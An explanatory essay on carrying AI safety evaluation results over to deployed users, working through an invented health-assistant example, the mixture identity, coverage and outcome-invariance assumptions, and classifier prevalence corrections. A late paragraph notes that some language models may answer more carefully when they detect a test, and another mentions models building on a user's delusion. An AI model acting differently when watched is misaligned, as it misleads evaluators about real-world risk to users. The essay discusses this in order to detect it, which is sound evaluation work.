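# Carrying AI evaluation results over to a deployed population with rare hard cases

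## From an evaluation sample to the people who use the system

Developers test an AI system before release on a limited set of cases, count the failed outputs and publish a score. After release, the system handles other cases, and its users determine what they are and how often each kind comes up. Carrying an evaluation result over to a deployed population means using the test to estimate how often the system will fail for those users. This is hardest for cases that are both rare and dangerous, because a test of ordinary size contains few or none of them.

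Medicine has the same problem. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) gives the example of a physician who treats whoever comes to the clinic but relies on cancer trials that may have enrolled no African Americans, a group at increased risk for many cancers. The patients who might come to the clinic are the target population. For an AI system, the target population is the cases it will handle in a stated product over a stated period, and the evaluation sample is the cases on which its developers tested it and graded its outputs. Degtiar and Rose use the term generalizability when the people studied are part of the target population, and transportability when at least some of them come from outside it. A company that tests on conversations from its own product has a generalizability problem, while one that tests on exam questions or on conversations written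 by contractors has a transportability problem.

### The running example

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A company has built an assistant that gives health advice and has tested it on 2,000 conversations. It sorts the conversations into three groups by the user's opening message. Routine conversations concern common, minor complaints. Difficult ones involve several illnesses or medicines at once. High-risk ones contain signs of an emergency, such as chest pain or an overdose. Each group is a case type, meaning a set of cases defined by features known before the system answers (statisticians call this a stratum). A grader, here a clinician, reads each reply and marks it as a failure if the advice is unsafe.

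The company also has an estimate of its deployment mix, the share of each case type in the target population.

| Case type | Conversations tested | Failures | Failure rate in the test | Share of the test | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,900 | 19 | 1% | 95% | 90% |
| Difficult | 96 | 12 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| High-risk | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 31 | 1.55% | 100% | 100% |

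The difficult and high-risk conversations are hard cases because failure is more likely than usual or has more serious consequences. The high-risk ones are also rare, at one conversation in 200.

A reader of the company's announcement would probably see one number from this table, the raw failure rate of 1.55%. That number is an average over the tested conversations, and the company's choice of conversations fixed how much each case type counts in it:

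0.95 × 1% + 0.048 × 12.5% + 0.002 × 0% = 1.55%

Suppose the company had tested only routine and difficult conversations, in equal numbers. If the failure rate for each type had stayed the same, the overall score would have been 6.75%. A test of routine conversations alone would have given 1%. A tester could produce any figure from 1% to 12.5% by choosing the mix, without changing the system.

### The mixture identity

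The average that matters to users has the same form as the company's score, with the deployment mix in place of the test's:

deployed failure rate = the sum, over all case types, of (share in deployment × failure rate on that type)

This is the mixture identity, and most methods for extending a test result start from it. With the shares in the last column of the table, it gives about 2.1%, assuming the zero for high-risk conversations is the true rate.

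The identity holds by arithmetic when its failure rates are those of the deployed system on its real users. The company has only the rates from its test, and when it uses them, it assumes that difficult conversations fail as often in deployment as in the test. Real users with several illnesses might write more vaguely than the people in the test did, which would make the assumption false.

Subtracting the test's average from the deployed one shows when the mix matters at all:

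deployed rate − test rate = the sum, over all case types, of (share in deployment − share of the test) × failure rate on that type

The differences in share add up to zero, so they would cancel if the assistant failed equally often on every type. The raw score would then carry over unchanged, however different the users were. A difference between test and deployment biases the score only if it involves a feature correlated with failure. For example, the share of users who write in the evening can differ greatly without biasing the score, as long as the assistant answers equally well in the morning and evening.

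Several fields arrived at this calculation. For survey samples whose members had unequal chances of selection, Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, weighted each member by the inverse of its chance, so a household with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 households. Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) studied covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. He weighted each observation by the ratio of its density in the new distribution to its density in the old. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, asked when the result of an experiment in one population holds in another. In their example, a medical trial in Los Angeles is used to estimate a treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If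 the treatment has the same effect in both cities within each age group, its overall effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's age shares. Epidemiologists call this standardization to a target population, and Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, list it among five ways to carry an effect from one population to another. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, applied the same reasoning to the performance of prediction models, which is close to how an evaluator of AI systems would use it.

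Most of this work requires more than a warning that populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that the literature on generalizing from studies mostly listed "threats", meaning things that might go wrong, and rarely stated "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result can be carried over. They suspected that researchers prefer threats because listing them looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. An AI developer who writes that "real-world performance may vary" has named a threat, whereas filling in the shares and rates in the mixture identity commits the developer to assumptions that others can check.

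### How far the mix can move a score

Steingrimsson and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation. They generated outcomes that depended on a single variable, with random noise that increased with the variable. High values of the variable were less likely to appear in the source data than in the target data, but the relation between the variable and the outcome was the same in both. They then fitted a model of the correct form and measured its mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Over 10,000 runs, the estimate from the source data averaged 22.5, while the true error in the target population was 45.8. When they weighted the source data to resemble the target population, the estimate also averaged 45.8.

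So the error doubled even though neither the model nor the world it described had changed. The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation was built to satisfy every assumption of the method and the weights came from a correctly specified model. The simulation doesn't show how often real differences are this large, but it does show that a good model can still have this problem. Steingrimsson and colleagues use the term "prediction error modifier" for a feature with which the model's error varies, such as case type in the running example.

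*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) is an economic model of AI systems that are good at one task and poor at a similar one. It illustrates the difference between a benchmark average and users' experience with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. Somebody who walks across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Long spans represent regions of the task space where the system has little knowledge to draw on. Gans concludes that users meet a system's weaknesses more often than a benchmark suggests. He gets this result because his benchmark counts each span once, whatever its length. A benchmark of olympiad problems would instead overstate how often users meet weaknesses if they mostly want help with emails.

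There is less evidence from real use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares the instructions on which developers train language models with the prompts that users later send, and reports that natural shifts between the two correlate with worse performance after deployment. A language model did the grading. The correlation could come from a change in the mix of questions, if users ask more of the types on which the model was always weak, or from the model failing more often within each type.

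Evaluators of language models have begun to separate these quantities. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how accuracy varies by case type, such as the difficulty level of a mathematics problem, and defines a deployment-weighted score in which each type counts according to its share in use. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a different distinction, between accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and "generalized accuracy", which the news site ExecutiveGov describes as performance across a broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy accounts for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark, but it does not by itself measure performance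 for users whose questions are of other kinds.

### Two questions for the company

The company needs to know how often its assistant will fail across all conversations in deployment, and how often it will fail in the high-risk ones. A low overall failure rate is very little evidence that the assistant handles emergencies safely, because emergencies make up only 0.5% of conversations. An assistant that failed in every emergency would have an overall failure rate just half a percentage point higher than an otherwise identical assistant that failed in none. In a million conversations, that difference is 5,000 people with chest pain or an overdose who received unsafe advice.

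Both answers have to come from a sample, and what the company can conclude from a sample depends on how it was drawn. In a simple random sample, every case in the population has the same chance of selection. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* notes that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator reduces to the plain average when all chances of selection are equal, so the plain average is the right estimate for such a sample. The company's 2,000 conversations are not a simple random sample of its target population. Such a sample would contain about 190 difficult conversations, and this one contains 96, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The 96 might still be a random sample of all difficult conversations, and the calculations that follow treat the conversations of each type as a random sample of that type.

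Even a perfect random sample differs from its population by chance. On routine conversations, the assistant failed 19 times in 1,900, or 1%. If its true failure rate there were 1.2%, 19 or fewer failures would still occur about one time in four, so the test can hardly rule out 1.2%. At a true rate of 2%, such a result would occur less than one time in a thousand. The chance of such a result is exactly 5% at a true rate just under 1.5%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Across many random samples, a bound computed this way will fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The bound is one-sided because the company is concerned only that the true failure rate might be higher than the one it observed.

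For the high-risk conversations, the observed failure rate is 0%, but the upper bound after four clean replies is above 50%. A certificate states that a failure rate lies below a given limit, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions, so it would have to use the upper bound rather than the observed rate. The bound accounts only for sampling error. If the clinicians missed unsafe replies, or the company changed the assistant after the test, the true rate can exceed the bound even if the sample was typical.

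### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can come from a rare input, such as a high-risk conversation, or from a rare output in response to an ordinary input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can receive different replies. For example, an assistant asked for the adult dose of a common painkiller might give the correct dose almost every time, but give ten times that dose once in 10,000 replies.

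Of every million conversations, 900,000 are routine, so a fault at that rate would produce 90 overdose instructions. A 1% failure rate on 5,000 high-risk conversations would produce 50 failures. The test would probably have missed the fault, because the chance that 1,900 routine conversations contain even one such reply is about 17%.

The company can look for rare inputs in users' messages, before the assistant replies, and collect more of them. But nothing in the painkiller question marks it as dangerous, so sorting and reweighting conversations by type will not reveal the fault. The company instead has to generate a great many replies to ordinary questions, or find a way to estimate probabilities too small to observe.

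Repeating questions does not make up for missing cases, though. If the company tested the assistant 500 times on each of its four high-risk conversations, it would have 2,000 graded replies. The company would learn a good deal about how the assistant's answers vary in those four emergencies, but almost nothing about how the assistant would respond to a different one.

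## Stating the claim and measuring how common the hard cases are

Nobody can check the 2.1% from the mixture identity without knowing which version of the assistant it describes, which users and months it covers, and what counts as a failure. Changing any of these details can change the number. A complete claim might be that, among adults who use the released assistant in its first six months, fewer than 3% of conversations contain advice that a clinician would mark as unsafe.

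Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, make a similar argument about self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in California had to report how often the automated system disengaged and how many miles the cars drove. Each company chose its own routes and conditions, so a low disengagement rate could reflect either a good system or easy driving conditions. Federal crash reports don't adjust for mileage, so a company with more cars on the road will have more crashes to report. Lin and colleagues conclude that the conditions of use are part of the claim, not a qualification to add afterwards.

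### Product, period and failure

A product includes safeguards as well as a model. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI objected that the safeguards can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked to a parent's account for long enough. Part of the dispute is whether the failure rate describes the product with parental controls running or the product a family has in its first few hours.

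The period matters because the mix of cases can change within months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from every day between April and September 2024. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and the shift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. By contrast, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 47% to 27% in a year mainly because existing users changed what they used it for. A company that forecasts its mix therefore has to consider both who will join and how its existing users' habits will change.

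Definitions of failure vary in strictness. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a response fails if it does not fully comply with the company's written descriptions of desired behaviour, even if it is not dangerous. The health company counts only unsafe advice as failure, so the same assistant would probably have a higher failure rate under a standard like OpenAI's.

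The claim must also name the cases it covers. An assistant that failed in every emergency could still meet the 3% limit, so any promise about emergencies needs a separate claim about high-risk conversations.

### Rates per reply, per conversation and per user

Evaluators can count failures per turn (one message and its reply), per conversation, per user or per completed task. A rate that looks small per turn can be large per conversation. If each of *n* replies fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

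1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI said its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In a 20-response conversation, a 1% failure rate per response gives an 18% chance of at least one failure, and a 14% rate gives a 95% chance.

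These figures assume independence, which is doubtful within a conversation. A model that has just agreed with a user's delusion will probably build on it in the next reply, so failures cluster in fewer conversations. Without the independence assumption, a 1% failure rate per response implies that between 1% and 20% of 20-response conversations contain a failure. The share is 1% if every response fails in the conversations that go wrong, and 20% if no conversation contains more than one failure.

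The same problem arises when converting a failure rate per conversation into a rate per user. Suppose each user of the health assistant has ten conversations during the period of the claim. If every conversation were an independent draw from the deployment mix, 19% of users would experience at least one failure. But people with several illnesses have them every time they write. If 9.5% of users had only difficult conversations and 90% had only routine ones, and the high-risk conversations again contributed no failures, 16% of all users would experience at least one failure. The share would be 74% among people with several illnesses and 10% among people with routine complaints. The failure rate per conversation is 2.1% in both calculations.

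OpenAI has published the prevalence of several kinds of hard case in both units:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the row on suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Dividing one share by the other would therefore be a mistake.

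The two figures for psychosis and mania show how strongly cases cluster within users. Chatterji and colleagues report 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. If 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania and were scattered at random, about 0.26% of users would send at least one in a week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, which implies between three and four such messages per affected user. The two sources describe different months and the shares are rounded, but even 0.005% of messages, the lowest share that rounds to 0.01%, would give 0.13% of users if scattered at random. Using the formula above to convert a rate per message into a rate per user would therefore overstate the number of people affected.

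Users also differ in how much they write. An average over conversations counts a daily user many times, rather than once as an average over users would. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active Copilot users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks than occasional users did. A failure rate per conversation can therefore be a poor estimate of how often the assistant fails people who open it only once, perhaps in an emergency.

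### Choosing case types

The company needs to recognize a case type before the assistant answers. If it defined difficult conversations as those in which the assistant gave unsafe advice, the failure rate would be 100% on those conversations and zero on the rest, however good the assistant was. The share of difficult conversations in deployment would then equal the deployed failure rate, so the company would already have to know the number it wants to estimate.

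Some tests deliberately select hard cases. OpenAI chose the conversations in its mental-health evaluations because they were likely to draw out undesired responses. Its updated GPT-5 model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by the share of messages about suicide would not give the failure rate in deployment, because the test conversations were selected to be harder than typical ones. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

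Features that appear late in a conversation cause a less obvious version of the problem, because the assistant's earlier replies influence what the user writes next. A user who gets a dismissive answer about mild chest pain may never mention that it is getting worse, and the conversation would then count as routine because the assistant had failed. Sorting by the opening message avoids this, but it puts emergencies that appear later among the routine or difficult conversations. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei on "relational drift", in which people who use a chatbot for everything else gradually turn to it for personal advice. The company can keep its rule if its test conversations run long enough for such shifts to occur, because the failure rate for routine conversations will then include any failures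 that follow them.

A case type also has to be related to failure, and broad labels can hide that relation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found distinct groups among prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing", such as planning an act and writing a role-play. If a model handles role-play well and planning badly, its failure rate on the label depends on the mix of the two, which may differ between test and deployment. Finer types reduce this risk but leave fewer tested cases in each. The company's four high-risk conversations are too few to give reliable separate failure rates for chest pain and overdose.

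Finally, the company must be able to measure the feature both in the test and in deployment. Age may well predict failure, but the company can't sort by age if it doesn't know how old its users are. The sorting rule should also be the same in the test and in deployment. If clinicians sort the test conversations and an automatic classifier sorts the live ones, "high-risk" may mean two different things.

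### Where the deployment mix comes from

The most direct source is the product's own logs, although a company has none before its first release and logs are rarely complete. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and classified one message from each. They excluded users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18, or were logged out, as well as deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and business and education plans. Each exclusion has a good reason, but several could remove a disproportionate share of hard cases. For example, someone who has asked about an overdose may be more likely than average to delete the conversation.

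Outside researchers usually have to rely on public data. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one such dataset, *WildChat*, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a website used mainly by AI developers, and collected just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later version of WildChat with Copilot and found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users. WildChat also contained many prompts with identical templates, which probably came from software. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found WildChat a useful rough predictor of failure rates in ChatGPT, but they note that its conversations are two to three years out of date, mostly very short, and almost never involve an AI agent using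 tools. People may also avoid mentioning emergencies when they know that researchers will publish their chats.

Published figures from other companies are easy to obtain, but they describe other products. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, and they contrast this with an earlier finding of 33% for work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Even within one product, a rate depends on which messages are in the denominator. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about health (The Decoder, *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*). Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent make up 0.05% of all ChatGPT messages. If all of them counted as health messages, they would make up as much as 1% of that category. A developer who used the 0.05% figure for a health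 assistant would then underestimate the assistant's share by a factor of up to 20.

Surveys can reach people whose conversations aren't in any log. Mills Rodrigo reports that in a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental-health advice. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share was 22.2%. These are shares of people, so they don't show how many conversations each person had or how many were emergencies. They also depend on what people are willing to report.

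Yu and colleagues used surveys in this way to estimate how often US teenagers bring mental-health problems to chatbots. They multiplied the number of teenagers who ask AI for such advice by an assumed number of interactions a month, each platform's share of use, and the prevalence of each problem in a national youth survey. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the standard equally often, in 12.5% of responses. Yu and colleagues still estimated about 14 times more potential harm from the OpenAI model, mainly because they put its platform's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They also assumed that each problem is as common in teenagers' conversations with AI as among the teenagers surveyed.

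### Correcting a classifier's count

Nobody can read a million conversations, so companies use classifiers to count the rare ones. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it leaves alone. Suppose the health company's classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, and flags 0.9% of conversations in a pilot. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, converts this into the true share:

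true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.009 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.004 / 0.795 ≈ 0.5%

This is where the 0.5% in the company's deployment mix comes from. In a million conversations, 5,000 would be high-risk, and the classifier would flag 4,000 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.5% of the other 995,000, or 4,975, so more than half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms.

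The estimated share depends heavily on the specificity. It would be 0.75% at a specificity of 99.7%, 0.25% at 99.3%, and zero at 99.1%. Any lower specificity gives a negative share, a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong. Lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only to 0.58%.

Measuring specificity this precisely requires reading many conversations. If clinicians checked 2,000 conversations that were not high-risk and found that the classifier had flagged 10, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from about 99.1% to 99.8%. The corresponding true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%. It takes less reading to check a random sample of the flagged conversations and find what fraction are truly high-risk. The true share is then the flagged share times that fraction, divided by the sensitivity. If about 45% of 400 flagged conversations were truly high-risk,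 the estimate would lie between roughly 0.45% and 0.56%, assuming the sensitivity is 80%. That assumption is hard to check because the missed cases are scattered among the 99% of conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

Both methods assume that the classifier's error rates on live conversations match its measured error rates. When signs are very rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. A classifier with a specificity of 99.99% would flag 0.01% of messages even if no user showed signs of psychosis, and 0.01% is the share that OpenAI reports. OpenAI's post does not give the sensitivity or specificity behind its figures, and OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

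Missed cases can matter just as much. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of user messages and the other 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When they checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier had missed a good deal of what the other found. With more than two million messages, sampling error in these shares is negligible, but one classifier's estimate is about a third higher than the other's.

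### From an uncertain mix to the final estimate

An error in the estimated share of difficult conversations changes the average failure rate in proportion to the difference between the difficult and routine failure rates. If difficult conversations make up 11% of deployment instead of 9.5%, and routine ones correspondingly less, the deployed failure rate rises by 1.5% × (12.5% − 1%), or about 0.17 percentage points. At 8% it falls by the same amount. Sampling error in the difficult failure rate matters more here. With 12 failures in 96 difficult conversations, the usual 95% margin is about 6.6 percentage points, which adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the average. The company would gain more from testing additional difficult conversations than from refining its estimate of their share.

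The failure rate in high-risk conversations does not depend on how common those conversations are, so it can be stated without the 0.5% figure. The number of people harmed, however, depends on both the failure rate and the share of conversations that are high-risk. If the true share were 0.25% or 0.75%, a million conversations would include 2,500 or 7,500 emergencies, and the expected number of failures would change in proportion.

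### Multiplying benchmark failures by prevalence

Yu and colleagues have proposed a simple way to bring prevalence into published safety scores. Reviewing 210 safety benchmarks, they found that 79% used pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure, which treats every category of harm as equally common. They suggest reporting a calibrated frequency instead:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

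Each result is one term of the mixture identity. The table gives the figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalence figures from WildChat.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
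| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15% |

(The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The figures here are from its appendix, where they agree with the formula.)

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are close, but their calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of almost ten. Yu and colleagues present this as a point about orders of magnitude and acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample. They also note that the calculation ignores severity, which matters greatly for self-harm, the category with the lowest result.

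A refusal rate is an awkward measure for hard cases of this kind. AIR 2024 counts only clear refusals, so the formula treats an ambiguous answer as a failure. It also treats every refusal as safe, even a bare refusal to a person in crisis who may have needed a helpline number. Another model in the comparison, Claude 3 Sonnet, refused every self-harm prompt, so its calibrated frequency is zero. All the self-harm rates are multiples of one-ninetieth, so the category probably contains 90 prompts, and a model that refused all 90 could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

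The multiplication also assumes that a model fails on WildChat's requests in a category as often as it fails on the benchmark's prompts. AIR 2024 tests single prompts, while about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. A request for a love scene in a novel and a request for illegal material can both count as sexual content, and a model may refuse one and answer the other.

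## The assumptions that let a result carry over

Outcome invariance means that, among cases with the same measured features, failure is as likely in deployment as in the evaluation. Multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by prevalence relies on one form of this assumption. A second condition, coverage (statisticians call it positivity), is that every kind of case in the target population could have appeared in the evaluation sample. Steingrimsson and colleagues proved that, given a random sample from each population, these two conditions are enough to calculate a system's average error in a population where nobody has graded its outputs.

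### Outcome invariance and coverage

Let *X* stand for the measured features of a case and *Y* for its outcome. Let *S* = 1 mark the population from which the evaluation sample came and *S* = 0 the target population. Outcome invariance says that, for every value *x* that occurs in the target population,

f(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = 1) = f(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = 0)

where f is the probability distribution of the outcome. In the running example, *X* is the case type and *Y* is whether a clinician marks the reply as unsafe. The condition then amounts to three equations, one each for routine, difficult and high-risk conversations, and each says that the true failure rate for that type is the same in both settings.

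Coverage says that, for every *x* that occurs in the target population,

Pr(*S* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > 0

Coverage concerns what could have entered the sample, so four high-risk conversations are enough to satisfy it for that type, although they are too few to estimate the failure rate well. Every type of case that occurs in deployment must have had a chance of entering the test, but the test can also include cases that no user will ever bring. Those do no harm, because their share in deployment is zero. A broad type can have coverage even if some kinds of cases within it could never have been tested. If the company's test could never have included an overdose, the high-risk type still has coverage, but the missing overdoses are a reason to doubt outcome invariance for that type.

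Finer features therefore make invariance more plausible and coverage harder to achieve. Degtiar and Rose point out that the features cannot include one that completely separates the two populations, such as hospital type when researchers carry results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Authorship is such a feature when a company tests only on conversations written by contractors. If the assistant performs better on contractors' messages than on users' messages, no choice of weights can correct for the difference, because the test contains no users' messages to weight more heavily.

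It is hard to know in advance which features matter. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. One case was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. The two versions were equally serious, and a company would probably put them in the same case type. The measured failure rate for that type would then depend on how many of the company's test messages happened to mention laboratory results, which most users don't have.

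A company can check coverage before release without grading anything, by looking through a pilot for kinds of conversation that its test could not have contained. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) suggests using study designs and summaries of the features to check coverage. Outcome invariance is harder to check because confirming it takes graded outputs from deployment, but the company can look for evidence against it before release. For example, clinicians may have invented some of the test's difficult conversations and patients written the others. If the assistant fails much more often on one set, the label "difficult" leaves out something that affects failure.

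### Deriving the deployed failure rate

Let *L* be the loss on a case, which can be any number that measures how bad the output was. For pass-or-fail grading, *L* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its average is the failure rate. The company wants to know the average loss in the target population, E[*L* | *S* = 0].

The derivation starts by averaging within each set of features and then across them, which is possible for any average:

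E[*L* | *S* = 0] = E[ E[*L* | *X*, *S* = 0] | *S* = 0 ]

The inner average is the failure rate for one case type in deployment, which the company does not know. Outcome invariance allows it to substitute the failure rate for the same type in the evaluation:

E[*L* | *S* = 0] = E[ E[*L* | *X*, *S* = 1] | *S* = 0 ]

Coverage guarantees that the new inner average exists for every case type that users will bring. The company can estimate this average from its graded test. To estimate the outer average, it needs only the features of a random sample of deployed conversations, not grades. With three case types, the formula is the mixture identity with test rates in place of deployed rates. This calculation gave the company's 2.1%.

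The same quantity can take the form of a weighted average over the tested cases, which is the basis of the reweighting estimators.

None of these steps depends on how the system produces its output or whether the output is any good. Steingrimsson and colleagues stress this because statisticians often have to assume that a prediction model is correctly specified, meaning some setting of its parameters would give the true average outcome for every input. In their simulation they also fitted a model of the wrong form, which left out a squared term. Its average error was 34.5 in the source data and 66.3 in the target population, and the weighted estimate was also 66.3. The two populations must share the same relation between features and outcome, but nobody has to know what that relation is. The result therefore applies to a chatbot, which is not a model of any outcome in this sense.

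Outcome invariance is a stronger assumption for a chatbot. The prediction models in the simulation used only the measured features, but the health assistant reads the whole conversation, while the company records only its type. If *X* were the full text, invariance would hold almost automatically for an unchanged system and grader, but coverage would fail because hardly any two conversations are identical. With three types, coverage is easy, but the company has to assume that the many differences among conversations of the same type either balance out or don't affect the outcome.

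### When equal averages are not enough

Outcome invariance requires the whole distribution of outcomes to match. For some measures of error, an equal average is not enough. Suppose a model predicts that patients with a certain infection will recover in 10 days. In the test, half recover in 9 days and half in 11, so the mean squared error is 1. In deployment, half recover in 5 days and half in 15. The average is still 10 days, but the mean squared error is 25.

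With a yes-or-no outcome, the probability of failure determines the entire distribution, so a company that grades replies as safe or unsafe needs only equal failure rates within each type. If it instead scored severity from 0 to 10 and wanted to forecast the worst 1% of replies, equal average severity would not be enough. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* assumes equal distributions for a similar reason, since its method is meant to carry over quantities other than the mean.

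### The same system, behaviour and grader

Medical researchers make a further assumption when they carry a result over to new patients. According to Degtiar and Rose, study participants and new patients must receive the same version of the treatment, researchers must measure both groups' outcomes in the same way, and taking part in the study must not change the treatment's effect. Each requirement has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

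The tested system has to be the deployed one, including its prompts, tools and safeguards. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for survey respondents, limits its findings to the bare model because a deployed product may add its own prompts, document retrieval, filters and human review. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) is stricter and requires the measured features to include every input at deployment that affects the model's behaviour. For example, if only some users' assistants can search the web, tool access has to be part of the case type.

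Providers can also update a hosted model without notice. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a study protocol, calls for recording the date, the advertised version and a digest (a short fingerprint of the text) of each response. A digest is less useful for an assistant whose wording varies each time. The health company could instead run a fixed set of test conversations through the released product every week and compare failure rates, although a small set will reveal only large changes.

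The system must also behave the same way in tests as in real use. Some language models can distinguish the two, and a model that answers more carefully in tests will have a lower failure rate there than in deployment. To check for this, the company could make its test conversations look more like real ones, for example by adding typing errors and irrelevant details, and see whether the failure rate changes. A change would be a warning sign, though it could also happen because typing errors make messages harder to understand. If the rate stays the same, that is only weak reassurance, because the model might be responding to other clues.

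Whether a result carries over also depends on how users behave. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that inputs in an open-ended conversation may depend on the user's choices, the interface and the model's replies. A test with scripted user messages leaves out this interaction. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such differences between testing and use mattered in a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people used language models to identify a described patient's illness.

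| Setting | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Single prompts written by doctors | 95% |
| Single prompts written by patients | 83% |
| Conversations of several turns | 64% |
| Real users' own answers after using the model | 34% |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first two drops to "task assumptions", which evaluators can test by collecting realistic conversations. They attribute the last 30 points to "outcome assumptions" about what people do with the advice, and testing those requires an experiment with people. They warn that the sizes of the first two drops depend on the order of the steps, and that the numbers may not apply elsewhere. The last drop is what remained after the first two, so it includes the effect of any other difference between the simulated conversations and the trial. The health company's definition of failure does not count cases where a user ignores good advice, so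 the company could forecast its failure rate correctly and still greatly overestimate how much the assistant helps people.

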